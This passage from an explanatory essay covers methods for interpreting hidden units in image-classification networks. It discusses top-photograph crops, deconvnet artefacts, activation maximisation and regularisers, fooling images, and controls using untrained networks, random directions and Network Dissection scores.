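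They reduced the filters from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7 pixels and the stride from 4 to 2. The new layers looked cleaner, and top-5 error fell, meaning that the correct label was missing from the network's five best guesses for fewer photographs. On the validation set, this error was 18.1% for their copy of Krizhevsky's network and 16.5% for the new one. The smaller filters and stride may not explain all of the improvement, because the new network also had denser connections in layers 3 to 5.

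They then tested whether the hidden layers were useful for other collections of photographs. A few ImageNet photographs also appeared in the new collections, so they first removed these from the training set and retrained the network. They froze layers 1 to 7 of the retrained network and trained only a new final layer on each collection.

On Caltech-101, with 30 training images per class, accuracy was 86.5%, compared with 84.3% for the best earlier method in the comparison. An identical network trained from scratch on Caltech-101 reached only 46.5%. The gain over earlier methods was much larger on Caltech-256, where the frozen layers gave 74.2% with 60 images per class and the best earlier result was 55.2%. Six images per class were enough to beat that earlier result. On PASCAL, whose photographs often contain several objects, the network averaged 79.0%, about three points behind the leading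 method.

Accuracy also rose with the number of layers kept. Linear classifiers trained on Caltech-256 reached 24.6% with activations from layer 1, 46.0% from layer 3, 65.6% from layer 5 and 71.7% from layer 7.

These results meet much of the LessWrong critic's demand that a "natural" representation should transfer to new domains, at least for photographs of single objects. They are also evidence against the idea that the hidden layers are a scramble that happens to give the right ImageNet labels, since such a scramble wouldn't be expected to help with different labels. But the new classifier uses a whole layer at once, so its success doesn't show that any one channel has a meaning.

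### Accidental companions and accidental themes

Olah and colleagues warn that photographs from a dataset mix the causes of an activation with things that merely accompany them. If birds' legs nearly always appear on a branch, nine photographs can't show whether a channel responds to the legs, the branch or both. Covering the branch would help distinguish these possibilities, as would generating an image from scratch, which need not include a branch.

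People also easily find themes where there are none. Suppose that 30% of photographs fit some loose description, such as "something round", and that a viewer accepts a description when at least six of nine photographs fit it. Nine random photographs will pass that test about 2.5% of the time, so a viewer with a hundred such descriptions in mind can expect to accept two or three by luck.

This objection applies to a loose theme such as "curved things, mostly outdoors", but not to the nine dogs, because a strict theme that fits every photograph is very unlikely to arise by chance. Hadji and Wildes call the subjectivity of interpretation a major limitation of visualisation, because the people who judge the pictures are usually the ones who invented the method. One precaution is to write down the theme after seeing half the photographs, then ask someone else to use it to pick out the other half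 from among random ones. Researchers have also automated the judgement by comparing each channel's activations with hand-labelled pixels.

### Projections that copy the photograph

A more serious problem with the deconvnet is that its switches come from the photograph, so they carry information about the photograph down to the pixels whichever unit one is studying. Zeiler and Fergus knew that a projection would resemble a small piece of the original image. Springenberg and colleagues went further and concluded that the deconvnet "does not directly visualize learned features". Their network had no pooling and therefore no switches, and the deconvnet could still display patterns from its first three layers but failed to produce sharp, recognisable structure from higher ones. They proposed guided backpropagation instead, which blocks a value at the rectifier if either the deconvnet or ordinary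 backpropagation would block it, and which gives much sharper pictures.

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, tested how much a projection depends on the unit it starts from. They kept the switches from one photograph and projected back from its most active unit, from another unit chosen at random, and from a random mixture of all the units in the layer. The three pictures barely differed, especially in the deeper layers. They also found that rectifying during the backward projection contributed more to the sharp outlines than the switches did.

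A deconvnet can seem to work because someone has already searched a large collection for a photograph that excites the unit. That photograph is informative about the unit even before the deconvnet processes it.

The mathematics explains how even an untrained network can produce a convincing picture. Let y be an image patch and w a random filter whose weights are independent draws from a bell curve with spread c. Average over many such filters, counting a filter as zero unless it responds positively to the patch. The components of w at right angles to y cancel out, but the component along y is always positive. The average is therefore

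E[w · 1(w · y > 0)] = (c/√(2π)) · y/|y|,

where 1(w · y > 0) equals one for a positive response and zero otherwise. The result is the patch itself, apart from its contrast. Each filter is pure noise, but the photograph determines which filters count, and that is enough to reproduce it. Max pooling makes roughly this selection, because the largest value in a block usually comes from a positive response.

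Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) developed and tested this argument in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. In a small random network without pooling, the deconvnet produced noise. When they added pooling, it produced a recognisable cat. In an untrained VGG-16, a much deeper network, the deconvnet reproduced every fine detail of the photograph.

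Training does change the picture, because trained filters drop some patches, such as those without edges. But even in a trained VGG-16, Nie and colleagues got nearly the same picture whichever label's score they projected back, and they confirmed this on 10,000 photographs. When they altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat, the gradient picture changed a great deal but the deconvnet picture stayed almost the same. Guided backpropagation did no better than the deconvnet on these tests, despite its sharper pictures.

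A network that has learned nothing can also produce a sharp projection, so sharpness is not evidence against the noise hypothesis. The crops don't have this problem, because they are chosen without the deconvnet. If a channel's strongest responses in 50,000 photographs are all to dog faces, that is true even if the projections are misleading.

The grass channel is harder to judge, because its crops had no obvious theme and only the projections suggest that it responds to grass. The projections leave out the foreground objects, which a plain copy of each photograph would have included, so they are some evidence that the channel does respond to grass. Covering the grass in each photograph and measuring whether the channel's activation falls would test this more directly.

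## Generating an image that excites a hidden unit

Activation maximisation generates an image by repeatedly changing the pixels to raise a chosen unit's activation. It uses the same calculus as training, but changes the image and keeps the weights fixed. In the earlier example of birds' legs on a branch, the branch should appear only if the branch itself raises the activation.

Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, trace the idea to work by Erhan and colleagues in 2009. The basic update is

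x ← x + η · ∂f(x)/∂x,

where x is the image, f(x) is the activation and η is a small step size. The whole procedure is short:

1. Choose a target, such as one channel, and fill an image with faint random noise.
2. Run the image through the network and record the target's activation.
3. Work backwards through the layers to get the activation's gradient, which has one number for each pixel value.
4. Multiply the gradient by the step size and add it to the image.
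5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, from a few hundred to a few thousand times.

For example, a unit with only two input pixels, a and b, and weights (3, −1) has an activation of 3a − b before the rectifier, so the gradient is (3, −1) for every image. With a step size of 0.1, each step adds 0.3 to a, subtracts 0.1 from b and raises the activation by 1. The activation would keep rising without limit, so the procedure needs a limit on pixel values or a penalty on large ones. In a real network, the gradient changes as rectifiers switch on and off, and the procedure can stop at a local maximum. Different starting noise can therefore produce different images.

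### Choosing the target

The target can be a single position in a channel, a whole channel, a layer or a label. *Feature Visualization* mostly uses channels. A channel target rewards the same pattern at every position, which is one reason the generated images are often full of near-identical copies of that pattern.

To generate an image for a label, one can maximise either the label's probability or its logit, the score from which the network computes that probability. Maximising the logit usually works better, because a label's probability can also be raised by lowering the logits of other labels. Suppose there are just two labels, "banana" and "other", each with a logit of 2 and a probability of 50%. Raising the banana logit to 5 makes "banana" 95% probable, but so does lowering the other logit to −1, and an image can do that without looking like a banana. Olah and colleagues got better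 pictures by maximising logits than probabilities, though they mention that the reason may simply be that probabilities are harder to optimise.

Optimising a photograph for a layer target produces the pictures known as DeepDream. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) introduced them, amplifying whatever a layer had already detected in the photograph. The usual layer target is the sum of the squared activations, Σ h². Its gradient is Σ 2h · ∂h/∂x, so each unit's influence on the next step is proportional to its current activation. If a cloud slightly excites a bird unit, the next step makes the cloud look more like a bird, which excites the unit further, until a detailed bird appears in the sky. Targeting low layers added strokes and simple ornaments, while targeting high layers added whole animals or buildings.

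Much of what appears in these pictures depends on the starting photograph. Horizons tended to fill with towers, and leaves with birds and insects. But Mordvintsev and colleagues also started from pure noise, repeatedly zooming in and applying the method to its own output. With a network trained on photographs of places, this still produced elaborate scenes.

The generated images also revealed a mistake that a list of accuracies would have hidden. One network's images for "dumbbell" contained dumbbells, but always with a muscular arm attached. Its training images probably included few dumbbells without someone lifting them. The arm remained because it affected the activation. Generating an image removes only incidental objects that have no effect on the activation.

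### Why the plain method produces static

With no restriction on the pixels, the result is mostly fine-grained noise that excites the target very strongly. Adjusting the step size doesn't fix this. If the procedure runs for long enough, some of the real feature tends to appear, but the noise still dominates.

Part of the cause is how the network shrinks its channels. When a filter three pixels wide moves along a row two pixels at a time, every second pixel lies under two positions of the filter and the others lie under only one. If the filter's weights all equal 1 and all the outputs matter equally, the gradient along the row is 2, 1, 2, 1, even though neither the image nor the filter has that pattern. In two dimensions the values are 4, 2 and 1, arranged like a checkerboard. Max pooling has a similar effect, because the gradient reaches only the position with the largest value in each 2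 × 2 block and is zero at the other three.

The grids from several layers of this kind overlap, and each step adds a little of the combined pattern to the image. Olah and colleagues think this is an important part of the explanation, but say they don't fully understand the noise. Another part is that photographs consist mainly of gradual changes in brightness, so the network is rarely trained on strong, very fine patterns. Zhu and Cangelosi point out that the gradient often has large components in those patterns. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples show less of the noise.

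If the image that most excites a supposed dog unit looks like television static, that is poor evidence that the unit detects static, though it understandably looked like support for the noise hypothesis. The static shows only how the unit responds at one extreme of the space of possible images, nearly all of which no camera will ever produce. A unit can respond to dogs across 50,000 photographs and respond even more strongly to some odd arrangement of dots.

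### Unrecognisable images with confident labels

The most striking results of this kind concern labels rather than hidden units. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced "fooling images", which people could not recognise but networks labelled with near certainty. The networks included a copy of Krizhevsky's network, often called AlexNet, and the digit classifier LeNet.

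"Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" mostly used artificial evolution instead of the gradient. The program kept the best image so far for each label. It repeatedly altered one of these images, chosen at random, and stored the result for any label on which it scored higher than the current best. In one version, each pixel was a separate number, and the images looked like static. In the other, a small evolving formula computed each pixel's colour from its position, which produced regular patterns with symmetry and repetition.

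For digits, the static and patterned images both reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations. For ImageNet, the static images had a median confidence of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although those for 45 labels reached 99%. The patterned images reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, similar to the confidence for real photographs. Nguyen and colleagues also used gradient ascent and again obtained mostly unrecognisable images with 99.99% confidence.

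The images suggest that the network's representation of a baseball is meaningful, although those percentages alone seem to indicate that it is gibberish. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, the "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Images for the digit 1 tended to have vertical bars. Closely related labels, such as three kinds of lizard, often got similar images within one run of evolution. People would not guess the label, but once told it, they could often see what the network had responded to.

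Better evidence comes from showing the patterned images to other networks. A second ImageNet network, with the same design but different random starting weights, gave 64.4% of them the same label as the first. With a thousand possible labels, unrelated answers would agree about 0.1% of the time. Both networks were at least 99% confident in the same label for only about 6% of the images, so the evolved images also depended on quirks of the particular network. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, still agreed on 17% to 21% of the images. If the networks' internal codes were arbitrary, they would agree far less often.

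Nguyen and colleagues' main explanation is that a classifier only has to tell the labels apart, not learn what a typical member of each looks like. The region of image space it labels "baseball" includes everything that looks more like a baseball than like any of the other 999 things, and photographs of baseballs occupy only a tiny part of that region. Red stitching is good evidence for a baseball if the only alternatives are lorries, terriers and so on, and extra copies of the stitching add to that evidence. When the researchers deleted repeated elements from the images, the classifier's confidence often fell, though only slightly.

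They also tried retraining the networks with an extra label for fooling images. For ImageNet, the median confidence that new patterned images reached fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. For digits, 15 rounds of retraining did not help.

### Remedies and what they cost

Getting a readable picture requires restricting the image with some penalty or constraint, called a regulariser. Each kind of regulariser can suppress or add visual details for reasons unrelated to the unit.

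The most direct way to reduce noise in the image is to penalise high frequencies, meaning detail that alternates between light and dark over a few pixels. One can subtract the squared differences between neighbouring pixels from the target, or blur the image slightly at every step. Edges and fur are also fine detail, so the penalty weakens them along with the noise. A bilateral filter reduces this damage because it smooths areas but largely preserves strong edges.

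With random movement, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image by a small random amount before each step, so only patterns that still excite the unit after the movement can keep growing. A filter with weights (1, −1, 1, −1) gives 4 on pixels with the same alternating values. If the pattern shifts by one pixel, the sum becomes −4, which the rectifier sets to 0. By contrast, an edge filter with weights (−1, −1, 1, 1) gives 2 on an edge with values (0, 0, 1, 1) and still gives 1 after a shift of one pixel. For most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization*, at each of 2,560 steps the program shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

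Random movements can make the resulting image excite its target much less. Fel, Boissin and colleagues measured this effect in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), using a vision transformer called FlexiViT. Vision transformers are a newer kind of network that compares patches of the image with one another instead of relying on sliding filters. The pictures made with random movements looked more natural, but their average label score was 3.22, compared with 12.4 without the movements. Random movements are also likely to misrepresent a unit that depends on very fine texture or an exact angle.

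Olah and colleagues' main technical contribution was a change of coordinates. The Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of waves, with coarse waves for broad areas of light and dark and fine ones for detail. Instead of changing pixels, their program changes a number z for each wave and multiplies it by a scale w, which is larger for coarse waves, to get the wave's strength in the image. If g is the gradient with respect to that strength, the gradient with respect to z is wg, and one plain gradient step changes the strength by

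w · (η · wg) = η · w² · g.

A wave with a tenth of the scale therefore grows a hundred times more slowly, although the exact ratio differed in practice because the optimiser adjusted its own step sizes. The scales make all frequencies equally strong on average for photographs, and a similar adjustment removes the tendency of red, green and blue to rise and fall together. Researchers call the result a decorrelated parameterisation.

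The new coordinates don't strictly penalise anything, since every image is still reachable. But the images in the article had not converged, and the target would have kept rising slowly with many more steps. The coarse waves have a head start, so when the optimisation stops may affect how clean the picture looks. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the new coordinates only speed up the optimisation or also influence which maximum it reaches.

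Short of using real photographs, a learned prior produces the most realistic images. Researchers train a second network, called a generator, to turn short lists of numbers into realistic images, then search for the list whose image most excites the hidden unit. The results are also the hardest to interpret, because a convincing ear may come from the network under study or from the generator, which has separately learned what ears look like.

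### GoogLeNet from edges to objects

Olah and colleagues used random movement and the new coordinates to make pictures for every channel in GoogLeNet. The earliest layers show edges, and successive layers show textures, then more elaborate patterns, then parts of objects, and finally things close to whole objects, such as animal faces and balls. Zhu and Cangelosi found a similar sequence in MobileNet, a much smaller network. Its early channels gave stripes at various angles, its middle channels gave honeycombs, grids and spirals, and its later channels gave fur, eyes and flower-like shapes.

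This agrees with the order that Zeiler and Fergus found using photographs. The agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone because the two methods have different weaknesses. Zeiler and Fergus's deconvnet pictures could copy structure from the photograph, whereas generated images are made without one. Generated images depend on a regulariser, which played no part in choosing Zeiler and Fergus's top nine crops. To tell whether a smooth, attractive picture reflects learning, one still has to compare it with what the same regulariser produces for an untrained network.

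One image per channel can also be too narrow. To get several different ones, Olah and colleagues optimised a batch of images together and added a diversity term, which rewards differences between them. For each image they computed a table G with an entry for every pair of channels i and j in a layer:

G(i, j) = Σ hᵢ(x, y) · hⱼ(x, y),

where h is the activation and the sum runs over all positions (x, y). The table records which channels are active together but not where in the image this happens, so moving the same pattern to another corner hardly counts as a difference. The diversity term is minus the sum of the cosine similarities between the tables of every pair of images.

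For one channel in the middle of GoogLeNet, adding the term produced four distinct arrangements of curves, where the ordinary method had produced one. For a channel near the end, it produced several types of ball. For the fur unit that had seemed to detect the tops of dogs' heads, some of the new images had no eyes, and one had edges that curved the other way. For the polysemantic unit, the new images showed cats, foxes and cars.

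Requiring the images to differ from one another can add unrelated details, such as stray eyes, just to make them distinct. The ball channel's images also mixed different sports together, where a person would have preferred a football in one image and a tennis ball in another. A collection of photographs separates such cases more naturally.

The target can also be a direction, such as a combination of two units. Olah and colleagues added a unit for black-and-white images to a unit for mosaics, and the generated image was a black-and-white mosaic. This gives some support to the idea that combinations of units are meaningful, although they selected the example and said they had almost no idea how to find meaningful directions in general.

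### A misleading picture with two pixels

The central difficulty with all these methods appears even in the two-pixel unit, whose activation is 3a − b. A correct picture should show that a bright second pixel lowers the activation.

First add a mild penalty on large pixel values and maximise

3a − b − (a² + b²)/2.

Setting the two derivatives, 3 − a and −1 − b, to zero gives (3, −1). The picture matches the weights exactly. Now subtract a smoothness penalty of (a − b)² as well. The conditions become

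3 − 3a + 2b = 0 and −1 + 2a − 3b = 0,

and the solution is (1.4, 0.6). The second pixel is now bright. Anyone who saw only the picture would conclude that the unit responds to brightness in both pixels, when in fact setting the second pixel to zero would raise the activation from 3.6 to 4.2.

Multiplying the smoothness penalty by a strength λ shows how the error develops:

| Strength λ | Picture (a, b) | Activation 3a − b |
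|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, −1) | 10 |
| 0.25 | (2, 0) | 6 |
| 1 | (1.4, 0.6) | 3.6 |
| 10 | (1.05, 0.95) | 2.2 |

The second pixel turns from dark to bright at λ = 0.25, and under a very strong penalty the picture is an almost even grey. The activation falls with each row of the table, and this drop is the only sign of trouble that could have been given to a reader alongside the finished picture.

A regulariser also amounts to an assumption about what images are usually like. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise. Maximising s(x) − λR(x), where s is the activation and R the penalty, is the same as finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(s(x) − λR(x)). The factor exp(−λR(x)) acts as a hidden prior, which sets how common each image is before the unit is considered. In the example with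 λ = 1, the two penalties together imply a correlation of 2/3 between neighbouring pixels. The unit's weights favour a bright first pixel, and under this prior a bright first pixel usually has a bright neighbour.

Generated images were supposed to leave out features that merely appear alongside the one a unit responds to, like the branch beside the birds' legs, but a regulariser can bring them back. If a generated image clearly shows a dog's ear, the unit may respond to ears, or it may respond only to a corner of fur and the regulariser has filled in the surroundings.

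The example doesn't show that the GoogLeNet pictures are wrong. A smoothness penalty contains no information about dogs, so it can't turn static into a dog's face by itself, though it can connect shapes, round them off and hide features that lower an activation. A learned prior is more likely to introduce a face that way because it does contain information about dogs.

### Newer methods

The Fourier method that worked on GoogLeNet works badly on many later networks. Fel and colleagues found that its images for a vision transformer contained far more fine detail than photographs do, which they did not see with older networks such as VGG. Their solution, MACO, separates each wave into its magnitude, or strength, and its phase, which determines where its peaks fall. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over ImageNet photographs and changes only the phases. This has some basis in psychology,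 since people rely much more on phase than on magnitude to recognise objects. MACO still uses random crops and adds a little noise at each step.

Other classifiers recognised MACO images more easily than the older Fourier images. When the images were generated for labels in a ResNet, a widely used convolutional design, six other networks gave the intended label to between 82% and 97% of the MACO images, compared with 20% to 64% of the Fourier images. In a study with 174 participants, MACO images also helped people judge which of two partly covered photographs would excite an output unit more, whereas the older images gave no significant advantage over seeing no images.

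But MACO can reproduce the two-pixel error exactly. With only two pixels, the "waves" are the sum a + b and the difference a − b, and fixing their magnitudes leaves only their signs to choose. The unit's activation can be written as

3a − b = (a + b) + 2(a − b).

Suppose that natural pairs of pixels have an average sum of magnitude 2 and an average difference of magnitude 0.8. The best choice of signs makes both positive, which gives (1.4, 0.6) again. Fel and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that an informative picture of a unit may have to depart from the spectrum of natural images. They also measured the loss of activation. On FlexiViT, the average label score was 5.05 without the optional mask that hides unimportant areas, 8.18 when they also removed the random crops, and 11.7 when they removed the added noise too, but the images became steadily less natural.

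*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) collects reference photographs and, instead of maximising an activation, adjusts the generated image until the activations in several layers have the same distribution as in the references. It sorts the values in each channel and penalises the squared gaps between the two sorted lists. If a channel's four values are 5, 4, 4 and 0 for the generated image and 6, 1, 0 and 0 for a reference, the average squared gap is (1 + 9 + 16 + 0)/4 = 6.5. Most of that comes from the two extra fours, so the method discourages repeating a pattern more often than the references do. For hidden units, it also weights each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the chosen unit. Grass in the background of the reference photographs is then less likely to appear in the image generated for a unit that detects beaks.

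VITAL's images are much clearer. CLIP, a separate network trained to match images with text, correctly labelled 66.6% of VITAL's images for ResNet50, compared with 69.1% of real photographs and 12.9% of MACO's images. In a study with 58 participants, people's own descriptions of VITAL's images were also closer to the correct labels.

However, these pictures are weaker evidence against the noise hypothesis than their quality suggests. To visualise a label, VITAL uses photographs with that label as references, and the basic version of its loss does not include the label's score. A researcher who supplies photographs of zebras should therefore expect stripes in the result. The picture is still useful because it shows what the hidden layers preserve about zebras, but its subject comes from the references. Sorting also discards the positions of the activations, which may be why the method has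 trouble with complicated spatial arrangements.

Zhou and colleagues return to an explicit prior, a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image through many small corrections. At each correction, they nudge the image towards a higher activation s(x). If p(x) is the diffusion model's distribution of images, they aim to sample from a distribution proportional to p(x) · exp(βs(x)), where β sets the strength of the nudge. Sampling has an advantage over searching for the single most probable image, because in a space with many thousands of dimensions that image can be quite unlike a typical one.

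Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 100 features of DINOv3, a large vision model, and adjusted each competing method so that its images reached roughly the same activation as the top ImageNet photographs. This made the comparison much fairer than most, since no method could look better simply by exciting the feature less. Four human raters scored how clearly the images shared a theme on a scale from 1 to 4, giving the new images an average of 2.92 and MACO's 1.92. A clear theme is not necessarily the correct one, though. Like other learned priors, the diffusion model may favour natural-looking images and miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network, as Zhou and colleagues concede.

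The features in that test were directions rather than single units. They came from a relative of the sparse autoencoder, an extra network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The choice between units and directions can matter more than the choice of regulariser. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) generated MACO images from the six units that contributed most to a prediction and tested whether the images preserved what had driven it. Top-1 accuracy was 0.92 for ResNet-50 but only 0.11 for a vision transformer. The transformer's accuracy rose to 0.99 when they used features from a sparse autoencoder instead of its own units. The choice of single units as targets was apparently much of the reason the transformer's representations had looked like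 noise.

### What to publish with the picture

Small choices can change the results greatly. Fel and colleagues found that other classifiers recognised most of the images MACO generated for a ResNet. But when Görgün and colleagues ran MACO on ResNet50, the network gave the intended label to only 29.4% of its own images. The two groups used different versions of the network and different settings, so both results could be correct, but a reader could not have detected the disagreement from one good image from either experiment.

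A careful report therefore gives at least the following:

- **The target.** This means the network, the layer, and whether "unit" refers to a channel, one position in it or a direction. For a label, it should say whether the program maximised the score or the probability.
- **The regulariser.** The report should list every penalty, random movement and prior, with its strength, along with the number of steps. Ideally it also shows the picture at two or three strengths, since the second pixel in the example would have changed from dark to bright.
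- **The number of runs.** If one run in ten happens to resemble something, the chance of getting at least one such image in 20 runs is 88%. The report should show all the runs, or a random selection.
- **The activation reached, compared with natural images.** The comparison must use the same measure for both. A generated image full of moderate copies can have a very high average across a channel and still have a lower maximum than an ordinary photograph.

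If the generated image activates the unit far more than any photograph does, it lies outside the unit's normal range and may be a poor guide to what the unit does within that range. If it activates the unit much less than the best photographs do, the regulariser has probably had too much influence. Similar activations are a good sign, but the regulariser may still have added details that the unit ignores. One can check a detail by painting over it and measuring the activation again, which would have exposed the error in the two-pixel case.

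## Controls: untrained networks, random directions and retrained networks

A picture of a hidden unit can look meaningful even when the network has learned nothing, because the apparent meaning can come from the photograph behind it, the regulariser or the viewer's imagination. A control tests for this by running the same procedure in a setting where no learned meaning should appear. Nie and colleagues ran the deconvnet procedure on an untrained network and got the photograph back in fine detail, so deconvnet projections are weaker evidence of learned meaning than they had seemed.

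The three most important controls are an untrained network, which has the same design as the trained one but random weights; a random direction, which is a random mixture of the trained network's units; and a retrained network, which has learned the same task from different starting weights. Anything the retrained network shares with the original is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

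### Untrained networks

An untrained unit still computes a fixed function of the pixels. Similar patches therefore give similar activations, and its top photographs can share a theme. Take a random colour filter of 3 × 3 pixels, and suppose that its nine red weights happen to add up to 4, its green weights to −1 and its blue weights to −3. On a patch of uniform colour (r, g, b), it gives

4r − g − 3b,

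which is 4 for pure red, 0 for white and −3 for pure blue. Small patches of photographs are often nearly uniform, so the filter's nine top crops would probably be mostly red, and a viewer might take it for a detector of fire engines.

Random weights can group images by colour, so nine red crops are poor evidence of learning, even though nine random photographs would almost never all be red. Nine dog faces in different colours and lighting are much better evidence, because random weights have no obvious way to group them.

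Generating images from an untrained network shows what the regulariser does by itself. A smoothness penalty can turn the static of a random filter into soft blobs, so similar blobs in an image generated for a trained unit may also come from the penalty.

In *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them*, Ramtoula, Lajoie and colleagues (2025) generated images for units in five trained vision transformers and one with random weights, all of the same basic design, to check that the patterns in the trained networks came from learning. They chose the units at random to avoid showing only the best pictures. But they did not score the pictures, so readers have to judge the difference by eye. They also used a step size ten times larger for two of the trained networks than for the others, whereas a control should ideally match every setting.

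### Random language models that score like trained ones

Interpretability scores don't settle whether a network's features are meaningful if an untrained network can get similar scores. Heap, Lawson and colleagues found that this happens with language models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained sparse autoencoders to extract features from Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and from copies of those models with random weights.

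Heap and colleagues automatically scored 100 features from each autoencoder. A large language model read text that activated a feature and wrote an explanation of what the feature responds to. It then received passages with certain words marked and judged, from the explanation alone, whether those words had activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. When Heap and colleagues instead gave every occurrence of a word a fresh random code, the scores fell almost to chance.

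That last result may have arisen because a language model converts each token, a word or piece of a word, into the same list of numbers every time the token appears. Random weights scramble this list in the same way each time, so a feature of an untrained model can reliably respond to the token "bank". The explanation "the word bank" is then correct and scores well, although the model has learned nothing about banks.

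Heap and colleagues found signs of this when they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, using the entropy −Σ p log₂ p, where p is a token's share of the total activation. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if the features became more abstract, but stayed low in the random models.

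The scores of trained and random versions overlapped less in the smallest Pythia models, and earlier researchers had found clear differences between the two in one-layer language models and models trained on chess games. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs because its useful concepts, such as a knight fork, may not be rare in the way that concepts in ordinary text are.

The warning applies only partly to images. Photographs have no tokens, and pictures of two dogs rarely have any pixels in common, so the input contains no ready-made code for "dog" that random weights could pass on. Random weights can pass on colour and perhaps some texture, as in the example of the red filter, so a high score for a colour or texture feature needs to be compared with the score from an untrained network. A feature that responds to dogs in many poses is harder to explain by random weights alone.

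### Random directions that look as good as units

A layer may hold meaningful information even if its individual units are arbitrary. An untrained network can't test for this, so the control is a random direction in the trained network. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues ran this control in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013).

Let φ(x) be the list of a layer's activations for image x. The usual search for unit i's top photograph finds the x that maximises

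⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩,

where eᵢ is a list with 1 for unit i and 0 for every other unit, and the brackets mean that one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Szegedy and colleagues replaced eᵢ with a random list v and searched the same images again. They used images that the network had not seen in training.

Szegedy and colleagues started with a convolutional network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The top images for one unit were mostly 5s, 0s and 6s, and they described the unit as sensitive to a round stroke at the bottom. The top images for a random direction were 2s with a loop at the lower left. They then repeated the experiment with AlexNet and photographs from ImageNet, and the top images for single units and for random directions again looked equally coherent. They concluded that the meaning is in the layer as a whole and that single units are no better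 than random directions for inspecting it.

This result contradicts the noise hypothesis, under which neither the units nor the random directions should produce coherent rows. It does support the doubt about whether individual units are special axes.

It is limited evidence even about axes. Szegedy and colleagues showed a few rows, judged them by eye and wrote the captions after seeing them. Coherent rows are also easier to get with digits, since there are only ten kinds.

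A row of top images can also look coherent when the direction itself is a mixture. Suppose that a layer has two units and that its activations are close to (3, 0) for dogs and (0, 3) for cars. The direction (0.8, 0.6) gives

- 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 0 = 2.4 for dogs, and
- 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 for cars.

As long as individual photographs don't vary much, the top nine for the mixed direction are all dogs, as they are for the first unit alone. The difference appears only lower in the ranking, where a cutoff of activation above 1.5 selects only dogs for the first unit but both dogs and cars for the mixed direction. Comparing units with random directions therefore requires looking beyond the top few images and using a score that doesn't depend on the viewer.

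### Scoring a channel against labelled pixels

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, introduced such a score. They assembled a collection of images, called Broden, in which people or programs had marked which pixels show each of 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. They then treated each channel as an attempt to mark those pixels:

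1. Run every image through the network and find the threshold that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions.
2. Enlarge the channel's map of activations to the size of the image and mark the pixels where it exceeds the threshold.
3. For each concept, count the pixels that are in both the marked region and the concept's labelled region, and divide by the number that are in at least one of them. The counts run over all the relevant images.
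4. Give the channel the name of its best concept if the result is above 0.04.

The ratio in step 3 is called intersection over union, or IoU. If a channel marks 100 pixels, dogs cover 300, and the two regions share 80, the union has 100 + 300 − 80 = 320 pixels and the IoU is 80/320 = 0.25. A perfect match would give 1. Bau and colleagues scored each layer by counting the distinct concepts its channels detected.

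The automatic labels agree reasonably well with human judgement. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, people had described 194 of the 256 channels to other people's satisfaction. For these channels, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human descriptions. In the first layer, raters accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, partly because Broden has few words for simple patterns.

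Bau and colleagues also found almost no colour detectors in a network trained to colour grey photographs, as a sound method should, since that network never received colour as input. When they scored the AlexNet during training, detectors for objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 steps of 256 images, roughly one pass through the 2.4 million training photographs. Object detectors would have been there from the start if the design of the network or the choice of labels had been enough to produce them.

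### Rotating a layer

Bau and colleagues then tested the claim about random directions. They applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, replacing them with 256 mixtures at right angles to one another. The mixtures detected 80% fewer concepts than the original channels. If most directions were equally meaningful, they would have detected different concepts but about as many. When the researchers rotated the layer gradually, the number of concepts fell as the rotation increased.

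Rotation loses no information, because a later layer can undo it. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) confirmed this in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended version of the work, by retraining the layers above. Accuracy on Places365, a set of photographs of 365 kinds of place, was 51.9% after retraining on the original channels and 51.7% after retraining on the rotated ones. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, and the number of detectors fell substantially in both.

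Zhou, Bau and colleagues also compared the best channel for a concept with the best rotated direction. For heads, the rotated direction's top images looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the channel's, as the dog-and-car example would suggest. This largely reconciles the two findings. Szegedy and colleagues were right that random directions can have coherent top images, but wrong to infer that units have no advantage.

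In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues used generated images and photographs to examine random directions, and found that these often seem interpretable, but less often than single units do. The article's illustrations of random directions don't show how often such directions seem interpretable, because the researchers hand-picked interpretable ones.

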